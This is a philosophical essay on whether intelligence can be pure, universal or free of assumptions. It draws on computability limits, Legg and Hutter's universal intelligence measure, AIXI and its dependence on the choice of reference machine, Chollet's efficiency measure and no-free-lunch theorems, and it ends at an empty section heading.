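No program can solve an undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, in every case. This limit applies to a mind only if the mind can do no more than a Turing machine. Even then, a clever mind might be able to solve the halting problem for most of the programs it cared about, as programmers often do.

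A computer could solve other problems eventually, but perhaps not in a reasonable time. For some of these, a proposed solution is easy to check but apparently hard to find. One example is choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP for the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" here means that the time needed does not grow too steeply as the problem gets bigger. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

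At one operation per selection, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would take about nine months to examine all 2¹⁹³ possible selections from 193 objects. Ten more objects would increase that to about 750 years. Cleverer methods usually avoid examining every case, and an approximate answer is often good enough. But if P and NP are different, no method can quickly solve every problem in NP exactly.

The newsletter writer reggieraye says in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that this would hold for every possible reasoner. That slightly overstates the case, because the theorem would be about Turing machines. Most experts doubt that a quantum computer could solve these problems quickly, but that is a separate question.

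The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the exact present state of the universe and could work out its whole future from it. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, shows that no device inside a universe can reliably answer every question about that universe. His devices include anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Setting up a device includes choosing a yes-or-no question for it, and the device then reaches a conclusion. In Wolpert's sense, a device can infer something if, for every yes-or-no question about that thing, some setup guarantees the right answer.

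We can ask a device whether its own conclusion will be "no". If it concludes "yes", the right answer was "no", and vice versa. It will be wrong however we set it up, even if we tell it the answer beforehand. The same problem can arise with a question that doesn't mention the device. In a universe with the deterministic laws that Laplace had in mind, we could take every state in which the device's display reads "yes" and list the states they will lead to tomorrow. If we then ask the device whether tomorrow's state will be outside that list, its answer must be wrong.

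Wolpert's result assumes that the device is part of the universe it reasons about, that it can conclude either "yes" or "no", and that its conclusions must be guaranteed correct. It assumes nothing about the laws of physics. His follow-up, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), says that such limits hold even for agents that can compute more than a Turing machine can or send signals faster than light.

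The result means that a mind within the universe could not be infallible about everything, as Aquinas's God is supposed to be. But Wolpert also shows that for any particular question there is a possible device that can answer it, and he notes that we often have no interest in the questions a given device gets wrong.

### What scarcity would make minds share

Since every physical mind has limited resources, it needs some way of deciding how to use them. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. The theory ignores the cost of working out which action that is. Resource rationality includes it. As Griffiths explains, the agent chooses the computation *c* that maximises

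max over *a* of E*c*[*u*(*x*)] − cost(*c*),

where the first term is the expected utility of the action *a* that looks best after the computation, and the second is what the computation costs.

Suppose a shopper has to choose between two shops and knows that one is £4 cheaper, but not which one. If she guesses, she has an even chance of losing £4, so guessing costs her £2 on average. Looking up the prices takes ten minutes. If her time is worth £6 an hour, that costs £1 and she should do it. If her time is worth £18 an hour, it costs £3 and she should guess, even though she will pick the wrong shop half the time. A mind that could look up the prices in a millisecond should almost always do so. It would follow the same principle as the shopper but make fewer mistakes.

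Some human errors may therefore be worth accepting to save effort. But working out how much to think also takes thought, so at some point any finite mind has to stop calculating and rely on a habit or a rule of thumb.

Minsky argued that even alien minds would think in familiar ways, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He concluded that every intelligence will need symbols for objects, causes and goals, as well as subgoals, plans and memories of similar problems. If a scene has 50 features, they can be combined in about a quadrillion ways, so a mind that did not group them into objects would hardly ever see the same thing twice and could not learn from experience.

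Minsky also argued that some ideas are so much simpler than their alternatives that almost any search will find them first. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines. Most stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

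Arithmetic is also hard to change. If we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 + 5 must equal 3, which makes the numbers useless for counting. Minsky concluded that aliens would share our arithmetic, and he suspected that something similar was true of objects, causes and goals.

The argument is fairly convincing for arithmetic, but extending it from machines that count to minds that think about causes is a large step. Minsky admits that his arguments are "very weak" and may apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still worry about survival and controlling their surroundings.

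Subgoals are a good test, because Minsky expects aliens to use them, while Griffiths says that a mind with enough computing power would not need them. Griffiths seems to be right about the Rubik's cube, which has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions. A table of solutions would fit easily into Lloyd's 10³¹ bits. But Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for any such table, so a Go player needs some kind of shortcut.

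Scarcity guarantees that minds will take shortcuts, but they need not be ones we would recognise. Griffiths reports that Go experts found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not tell what goals the moves served. He explains that the systems choose moves likely to bring a small advantage many steps later. Minsky wrote in 1985 that he saw no alternative on the horizon as powerful as subgoals, but there now seems to be one, at least for Go.

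### What could still be very different

Minsky's list of methods that aliens would share with us also includes self-awareness, which he thought a problem-solver would need to look after its own welfare. It is less obvious what looking after itself would involve for a mind that exists as data on a computer. Someone could pause it for a century and restart it mid-thought, or copy it so that a digital version of our mathematician could work on two lemmas at once. Griffiths observes that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that can pass on what it has learned to another copy.

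Copying a large memory takes time. According to Lloyd, reading 10²³ bits one at a time would take thousands of years at a trillion bits a second. A mind with that much memory would need a great many channels working in parallel, or would have to share only the parts that mattered.

In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan considers minds that can merge as well as split. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Campbell about intelligent creatures that frequently divide, as amoebas do, and frequently fuse. After a division, each new creature has all the psychological properties of the original, and a fused creature keeps as much as possible of both mental lives. Campbell thinks such creatures could not have first-person thoughts, because their life stories would be too tangled.

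Shanahan worries that a creature constantly splitting and fusing would never finish a train of thought, so he imagines stable periods in between. The creature could then think "I", but the word would refer to someone who would be gone at the next split or merger. He suggests that if such creatures doubted everything they could, as Descartes did, they would more naturally conclude "there is thought" rather than "I think, I am". In his view, humans evolved a strong sense of a lasting self because it helped individuals and their offspring survive, and an artificial mind could lack that sense.

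Shanahan sets aside how two sets of memories would combine. Some cases seem easy. If one copy of the mathematician believes a conjecture and the other has found a counterexample, the merged mind can look at the counterexample and drop the belief. But if one copy has come to love number theory and the other is bored with it, no evidence would show which of them is right, and a merged mind with an average amount of interest might not suit either.

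A digital mind might also edit itself, which Sandberg calls "autoevolution". It would want to know what it would be like after a change, but the halting problem shows that no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do. It could limit itself to changes whose effects it understood, or try a change on a copy first while keeping the original paused. Humans cannot take either precaution with much confidence before a decision that will change their character, such as having a child.

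Shanahan thinks there may still be constraints on how a sophisticated mind could be organised. He suggests that creative thinking requires a huge number of parallel processes that can all work on one problem, which would give the mind a kind of unity while it was thinking. This conjecture is compatible with what he says about the self, because a mind could be unified at each moment without remaining the same individual for long. Its projects would have to outlast its splits and mergers, as a proof can outlast the mathematician who started it if someone else can follow her notes.

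## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans or animals?

We can call a mind that splits, merges and never ages "intelligent" only if the word's meaning doesn't depend on how closely the mind resembles us. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter tried to define it that way. They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and looked for what these had in common. Each describes an individual interacting with its surroundings, and most suggest that the individual has something to learn about them and can succeed or fail. Legg and Hutter dropped everything else and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

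On this view, reasoning, planning and memory are means to an end. A creature that lacked some of our abilities could still be highly intelligent if it had others that worked equally well.

### Goals without creatures

An agent can succeed only if it has a goal. In Legg and Hutter's definition, the environment sends the agent a number at each step, called a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The environment determines what earns the reward, so the same agent can face a chess game in one environment and a maze in another. If Legg and Hutter had built a particular goal into the agent, they could have tested it only on that goal, and explaining the goal in words would have excluded any agent that didn't understand language.

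One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if she is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so she should always guess one. But suppose each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so an intelligent player would eventually notice the bias and switch to guessing two.

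Legg and Hutter's definition gives defenders of abstract intelligence a way to describe goals without mentioning creatures, much as engineers can explain lift without mentioning birds. However, a brilliant reasoner that ignored its rewards would score badly. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. A mind that is pure in the bare sense has no drives, so their definition may be unable to measure its intelligence.

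### Measuring success everywhere at once

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- π is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
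- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen universal Turing machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal weights would make the sum useless. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that expects simple explanations will tend to do well in the environments with the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

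*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "non-anthropocentric", and its formula doesn't refer to humans, neurons or survival. An octopus, a company and a computer program would all have scores. Nobody could calculate these scores exactly, but a computer can approach the right values over time.

### How AIXI chooses an action

If universal intelligence measures how intelligent an agent is, we can ask which agent would score highest. Hutter's answer is AIXI, an idealised agent that he describes in a single equation. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it works. At each step, AIXI does the following:

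1. It considers every program that might be generating its environment, and discards those that would have produced different observations or rewards from the ones it has received.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−*l*), where *l* is the program's length in bits.
3. For each action available now, it works out the total reward it would receive on average over the rest of its life, assuming that it also chooses as well as possible later.
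4. It takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose that AIXI has two buttons and one press left, and that only two programs fit everything it has seen. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second, which is 13 bits long, the rewards are swapped. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI presses the left button, which has an expected reward of 8/9, compared with 1/9 for the right. If AIXI had a second press and the first gave no reward, it would discard the shorter program and press the right button.

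No computer could run AIXI, mainly because of the halting problem. A program that has produced nothing for a year might run forever, or it might give exactly the right observation tomorrow, so a computer could never confirm that it had finished weighing the evidence. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settled on the right action, but there might be no way to tell when they had settled. The infinite number of programs to consider is a smaller obstacle, because very long programs have so little weight that they would rarely affect a decision.

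Programmers can build rough approximations. Hutter reports that one such program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. This is some evidence that the theory describes something worth calling intelligence, although these games are a tiny sample of the computable environments.

### The choice of machine

K(μ) depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and there are infinitely many to choose from. These machines use different programming languages, so an environment with a short program on one may need a long program on another.

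For a long time, the choice of universal machine seemed harmless. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given a translator program of some fixed length. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that, as a result, the probabilities two universal machines assign to any string of data differ by at most a constant factor. This invariance result works well for prediction. When a program predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. An extra 100 mistakes would hardly matter after a million predictions.

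The same result does not solve the problem for universal intelligence. Suppose, for example, that there are only two environments. Agent A scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, while agent B scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The table gives their universal intelligence on two machines.

| | Complexity of first environment | Complexity of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
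| Machine 1 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Machine 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.125 | 0.5 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and the reverse holds on the second. Each complexity has changed by only two bits, which is consistent with the invariance result. A constant difference in complexity matters little over a million predictions, but here it multiplies or divides an environment's weight by a constant, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

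Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such differences do not average out, even though the real definition covers infinitely many environments. For any universal machine used to measure intelligence, there is another machine such that an AIXI built on it scores as close to the minimum as we like. And for any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI.

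### Why AIXI may never learn better

AIXI can also keep a bad assumption forever, because an agent's evidence depends on what it does. Someone who is convinced that opening a certain door would bring endless misery will never open it, and so will never find out that it was safe to open. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next 0 or 1 whether or not it guessed correctly, so the evidence eventually corrects it.

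Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof. They take an arbitrary policy that a computer can follow and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows it. If the agent ever deviates, it gets no more reward, which they call going to hell. They then choose a machine that gives this environment a very large weight. While AIXI follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence that the hell environment isn't real. AIXI deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

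In one example, AIXI earns a reward for each 0 or 1 it predicts correctly. If the policy is right only one time in three, AIXI will stick to it and do worse than someone guessing by coin toss. When AIXI cares only about its next reward, this particular problem disappears, because a threat about the future no longer affects its choices.

An agent can escape such assumptions by exploring more. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent that explores enough for its long-run average performance to approach the best still available to it, whichever machine we choose. This standard of intelligence is appealing because it does not depend on the machine, but an agent can meet it by entering a trap it can never leave, since nothing better is then available. An agent that explores enough to meet the standard would also have to take actions that it knew were probably disastrous.

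### Could AIXI be the best in some other way?

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a student gets 60 in French and 80 in chemistry. A classmate with 65 and 80 would show that the first student was not Pareto optimal, but a classmate with 90 and 79 would not. The definition of Pareto optimality uses no weights, so it does not depend on the choice of machine.

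Unfortunately, Leike and Hutter prove that every agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Suppose some challenger did beat a foolish agent in this way. The two must act differently at some point, or they would earn the same rewards. We can then describe an environment that leads both of them to that point, gives full reward forever to an agent that takes the foolish agent's action, and gives nothing to any other. A computer could simulate this environment because it only has to store a finite history and one action. The foolish agent does better there, which contradicts the assumption that the challenger does at least as well everywhere.

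If two agents ever earn different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. We can choose a universal machine that puts nearly all the weight on either of these environments, so which agent ranks higher depends on the machine we choose. *Realism about the external world* describes a standard practice of relying only on results that hold for every universal machine. If we did that here, we could never say that one agent was more intelligent than another.

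We might want to exclude machines built around an absurd threat. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define a natural one. We could require that a short program can translate between the machine and a reference machine, but then we would have to justify the choice of reference machine. The requirement may also be too easy to meet. For example, a machine could make AIXI follow a policy whenever AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, this machine needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, but that is short if the policy is to do nothing. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers what it calls a partial answer, restricting how a class of machines well suited to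 learning could assign weights, which narrows the search without identifying a specific machine.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still describe universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. But if each choice of machine has its own AIXI, there are many endpoints, which is why Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory. The formula avoids any reference to humans or animals but refers instead to a programming language that somebody has to choose.

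### Software without a body

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the problem is more basic than the choice of machine. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he argues that AI researchers have repeated Descartes' mistake. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controls the body through the pineal gland in the brain. Researchers now imagine a software mind that controls a machine through whatever interprets its instructions, a view Bennett calls "computational dualism".

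He writes the performance of an AI system as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the interpreter that runs it and *f*₃ is the environment in which it succeeds or fails. We can change the result by changing *f*₂ or *f*₃ without changing the software. Suppose a robot's program sends a 1 to turn left and a 0 to turn right, and it avoids a cliff by turning left. If someone swaps two wires, the same program will steer the robot over the edge. So it makes no sense to ask how good the program is by itself.

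Bennett is right about programs, but his argument applies more directly to people who imagine a pure intelligence as software that would be equally clever wherever it ran than to universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's π is a rule connecting histories to actions, so it describes how a complete system behaves. The robot with swapped wires has a different π and would get a different score. The problem with universal intelligence is that even if we specified every wire, we would still have to decide how much each environment should count. Leike and Hutter's results come from that choice.

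He addresses this by describing the mind, the body and the environment as one system. He combines enactivism, the view that thinking takes place partly through what an organism does in its environment, with pancomputationalism, the view that everything is a computational system. He starts with the possible states of the environment and defines a body by its vocabulary, the finite set of facts about those states that it can express. A task consists of some situations and the correct responses to them. A system learns a task by finding a policy that gives the correct responses in the examples it has seen, though the policy may or may not work in other cases.

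Many policies will fit the examples, and Bennett's system picks the "weakest", meaning the one that rules out the least, rather than the simplest. If someone has opened a lock on three Tuesdays, "turn the key clockwise" is weaker than "turn the key clockwise on Tuesdays", and it will also work on Wednesday. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) reports that choosing weak policies instead of simple ones improved the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500% in experiments with binary arithmetic.

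Bennett proves that no other rule generalises more efficiently, but he assumes that every task is equally likely. He argues that any other assumption would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. His assumption may still be arbitrary, because weighting tasks equally is itself a choice, and the vocabulary determines which tasks are counted. Bennett can reply that there is a largest vocabulary, which contains every possible fact about the environment's states, but he acknowledges that no real system could use it.

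In his 2025 paper, he also compares systems without using weights. He counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and more. This seems reasonable, but it leaves most pairs unranked. If agents A and B from the table can each complete a task that the other cannot, neither is more adaptable.

### How efficiently a system learns

Universal intelligence measures how well an agent performs, and an agent can perform well without being clever. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could score almost as well as AIXI by storing a list of what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet early on. The list might cover only the first few thousand steps, because later rewards count for very little. Nobody could compile such a list in practice, but a program that only looked up its answers would not seem intelligent.

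The AI researcher François Chollet avoids this result by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he makes it relative to a scope of tasks and takes account of three things:

- *Priors* are what the system knew at the start.
- *Experience* is the practice it has had.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is, roughly, how much the new tasks differ from those it practised on.

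Suppose two people take up the Japanese board game shogi with no experience of similar games, and one plays well after 50 games while the other needs 500. The first has shown more intelligence over this scope. If she had been a chess champion, her quick progress would be weaker evidence of her intelligence. The program with the stored list would get no credit, because everything it can do comes from its priors.

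Chollet's proposal fits how we ordinarily judge people better than Legg and Hutter's formula does, but it may not capture everything we mean by intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to learning efficiently. For example, a judge who decides familiar cases wisely may learn very little from them, but we would still call her intelligent.

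Chollet keeps humans as a reference point for intelligence. He says intelligence always relates to a scope of application, and that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar priors. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) endorses four such priors, called Core Knowledge, which some psychologists think all humans share. Chollet built his ARC-AGI tests from puzzles that are easy for ordinary people but hard to solve by memorising answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure skill at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

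Chollet's human scope seems to be a practical choice, since we could apply the same definition to the tasks an octopus faces, with an octopus's priors. Only the scope would then refer to humans or animals, and we could pick one that had nothing to do with either. But Chollet gives no reason to think that any scope is the right one for minds in general. Bennett adds that Chollet's formal measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, so it also depends on the choice of machine.

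### Bruiger's dilemma and the comparison with flight

Bruiger argues that a concept of intelligence based on humans, or on organisms that natural selection produced, does not describe a universal capacity. But if we base the concept on neither, there may be no consistent basis for a definition, and only the laws of physics would limit what could count as intelligent. He says universal intelligence would need a universal environment, one free of all particulars.

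He also observes that for any given agent, someone could design a test to defeat it, so no fixed test can measure general intelligence. Leike and Hutter use this kind of test in their proof. They describe an environment that punishes AIXI forever for its first action and rewards any other choice, then choose a machine that gives this environment most of the weight.

Bruiger proposes defining intelligence biologically, as the ability to survive, but this has serious problems. Bacteria have survived for billions of years, so they would be at least as intelligent as we are, and a mathematician who drowned in a flood would be less intelligent than a cat that escaped it. Defining intelligence this way also rules out lifeless intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether a lifeless system could prove theorems or make plans.

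It also doesn't matter much that we got the concept of intelligence from observing people. Our ancestors may have learned to count by keeping track of animals and tools, but numbers are not about either. The first half of Bruiger's dilemma therefore needs a further argument that the concept of intelligence is still about people.

The comparison with flight helps with the second half. Bruiger replies that birds and aeroplanes share a creaturely purpose, and that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do "the same" thing only if we ignore important details. Those details matter if we want to know what it is like to pitch, or why the pitcher bothers, but not if we want to know how fast the ball will reach the batter. Asking whether a system can solve a problem may be similar to asking how fast the ball will arrive.

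But flight doesn't support the idea of a single scale of intelligence either. A hummingbird can hover, an albatross can cross an ocean while hardly flapping its wings, and a jet is much faster than both but needs a runway. Nobody has a formula for which of them flies best overall, and anyone who wrote one would have to decide how much hovering matters compared with speed. We can still define flight consistently without reference to birds, measure its various aspects, and say which bird or aircraft is better for a given purpose. If intelligence is similar, Bruiger is right that there is no neutral basis for an overall ranking, but that doesn't rule out a definition.

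### More than one dimension

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they deny that this capacity can be expressed as a single non-arbitrary number. There are a great many possible goals and environments, with no principled way to divide them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different figure.

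One argument is that humans look much less general if we change the list of tasks. We cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Calling a language model unintelligent because its server does not work in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging us by how well we cope in the ocean.

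Psychologists do use a single number for human intelligence. Legg and Hutter explain that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers use this pattern to estimate a general factor called *g*. When abilities are correlated, their weighting matters less. But the pattern comes from studying humans, and a mind with a different design may not share it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think that a machine's IQ score is weak evidence of its other abilities. The same would apply to a pure intelligence, which might be excellent at number theory and very poor at recognising faces.

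This argument has limits. If one system did better than another at nearly everything on a long and varied list of tasks, it would count as more intelligent under most sensible weightings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The ranking depends entirely on the weighting only if we allow every computable environment, including those designed to punish a particular agent for being sensible.

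We can define intelligence without mentioning humans or animals, and we can often compare two minds over a specified range of tasks. But the phrase "the most intelligent possible mind" is incomplete in the same way as "the best possible vehicle". People who describe a pure intelligence as the upper limit of a scale need to say which tasks the scale covers and how much each one counts.

A measure of intelligence could weight each environment by how common it is in the universe. This would not favour humans or any other animal. But most of the universe is nearly empty space, so the measure would depend mainly on how well a mind could pursue its goals in a vacuum.

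## Could an intelligence have no built-in assumptions or specialisation?

A mind that is pure in the bare sense has no built-in assumptions and no specialisation. Without any assumptions, it could not learn anything beyond what it had already observed. Such a mind might still seem to have an advantage, because we usually think of assumptions as a source of error, and it might seem equally ready for a jungle, a chessboard or empty space.

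### Why learning requires assumptions

Suppose a traveller finds a red berry, a blue berry and a black berry on an island whose plants she knows nothing about. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible combinations. She eats the red and blue berries and comes to no harm. This rules out six combinations, so either all three kinds are edible or only the black one is poisonous.

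Both possibilities fit her evidence and differ only on the black berry, which she hasn't tried. If she expects it to be safe, she is assuming that the island's berries are alike in this respect. Someone who assumed that very dark berries are dangerous would reach the opposite conclusion after the same two meals. Tasting more berries does not remove the problem. If there were 20 kinds and she had tried 19, her evidence would still allow the last to be either safe or dangerous.

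Computer scientists use the term *inductive bias* for the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. "Bias" here doesn't imply a mistake. A learner without any inductive bias could remember which berries it had eaten, but that experience would never affect what it expected from a new berry.

A mind could do without inductive bias if it only drew conclusions that followed logically from what it knew. It could do a good deal of mathematics this way. But it couldn't use past experience to predict whether the floor would hold its weight tomorrow, and the usual definitions of intelligence require an ability to learn.

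### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal every morning and uses the previous days to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. One rule always predicts more of the same, another always predicts a change, and another predicts "tasty" whatever happens. Across all eight histories, every rule does equally well. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every day in the last.

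David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in the 1990s. In his theorem, a *target function* gives the correct label for every possible input. The learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. Averaged over all target functions, with each counted equally, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on the inputs it has not seen. If there are two labels and both kinds of mistake count equally, that error is 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

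Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes two scientists who have the same collection of learning methods and test them on held-back data. One scientist then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the method that did worst. The two are equally successful on average over all target functions. Almost anyone would prefer the first scientist's approach, and Wolpert argues that this preference reflects an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to state precisely.

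The theorem depends on counting all target functions equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If every labelling of the berries is equally likely, the black berry has an even chance of being poisonous no matter how many others the traveller has tasted, so all learners do equally badly.

Wolpert says the equal weighting is a tool for proofs, not a claim about the world. He adds that it isn't enough to point out that the real world is different, because some possible differences would favour the second scientist. This is correct, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald, replying to his earlier work, argue that the burden of proof is his, because he never justifies the equal weighting.

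They keep a weaker result that does not involve averaging. For any rule for drawing conclusions from data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. This rules out a learner that has no inductive bias and succeeds everywhere.

### Is a preference for simplicity a specialisation?

A mind might still manage with one very broad assumption, such as that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that this assumption works well across many subjects. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Among strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of data with no pattern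 to learn, whereas programs can greatly compress the data sets that people actually work with.

Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a neural network designed for recognising images on these pictures. The network made good predictions, even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection of the kind found in photographs. The team also found that untrained language models with random parameters produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than expected by chance.

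The second result is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a mind without assumptions by simply not adding any. The untrained models had a bias towards repetition because of how they were built, though nobody had put it there deliberately. The first result is good evidence that one learner can handle subjects with little in common. It is weaker evidence of how much of the universe is simple, because people mostly record data in which they hope to find a pattern.

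Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think learning has to rest on any general assumption about the world. On their view, many standard algorithms take both data and a model, which contains the user's assumptions about the problem. A doctor and a weather forecaster can use the same algorithm with different models, and mathematicians can prove that it does well relative to either model. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes clear that such proofs don't provide an absolute justification for any particular model.

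This suggests that a mind could avoid built-in assumptions by having a general procedure and getting its assumptions from someone else. However, it would then depend on whoever supplied them. If it instead chose its own models in response to what it observed, its method of choosing would be a rule for drawing conclusions from data, and that rule would have an inductive bias.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks every mind has to be specialised. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that any measure of complexity will count a tiny number of things as simple and almost everything else as random. Wolpert likewise treats a preference for short programs as one more assumption about which problems are likely. Which programs are short depends on the choice of reference machine, as in the definition of universal intelligence.

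A preference for simple patterns is an assumption, but calling it a specialisation may be misleading, because a specialist usually gives up something that other people can do. Suppose a telephone company assigns its numbers at random. A learner that looks for simple patterns cannot work out a stranger's number from his name, but neither can anyone else without luck or a directory, so the learner gives up very little. It would give up more if there were patterns with simple descriptions in some other language but enormously long ones in its own. A mind with a different idea of simplicity might learn these patterns quickly, even though they would look like noise to us.

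### Chomsky and Fodor on scope and limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that any mind that can learn a great deal from a little evidence will also have limits. Children learn to speak from a few years of patchy examples, which are consistent with countless grammars. Chomsky concludes that children are born with mental structure that rules most of these out. This structure enables ordinary language use, which Chomsky describes as "innovative without bounds" in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014).

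The same structure should make some languages impossible for children to learn in the normal way. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions experiments by the linguist Andrea Moro on languages impossible for the human brain. Such a language might put the word "not" after the third word of every sentence.

Chomsky makes a similar argument about understanding in general, comparing the mind's growth to the body's. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Without such instructions, an embryo would become a shapeless lump rather than being free to take any form. He points out that rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which they have to turn right at every junction with a prime number. Since we are organisms and not angels, he expects some things to be as far beyond us as prime numbers are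 beyond rats. A review of his book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his distinction between *problems*, which we may be able to solve, and *mysteries*, which we never will.

A creature that can think of infinitely many things could still have limits like these, just as there are infinitely many even numbers but none of them is odd.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed a version of the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thinks perception depends on modules, which are fast, specialised systems that cannot use most of what we know. This is why two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after we have measured them. He contrasts modules with central systems, which we use to decide what to believe and which can draw on information about any subject. Fodor argues that being unspecialised does not make these systems capable of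 every thought, because a mind must have some structure to have beliefs. A brick, for example, has very little structure and believes nothing. Whatever structure a mind has will probably restrict what it can think.

If Fodor is right, a mind without specialisation could still have limits on what it could think. His argument seems strong against a mind with no structure at all, but it gives less support to the idea that some truths must always be beyond a mind's reach, because structure can make some ideas more likely to occur to us without excluding any. The traveller who assumes that berries are alike, for example, will change her mind if the black one makes her ill. Goldblum and colleagues recommend building learners in this way, with a wide range of hypotheses and a mild preference for simple ones. Such a learner might take a very long time to reach some truths, but none would have to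 be unthinkable. Similarly, we can understand the rule about the third word as a puzzle, even if no child could pick it up as part of a native language.

### Are humans already universal?

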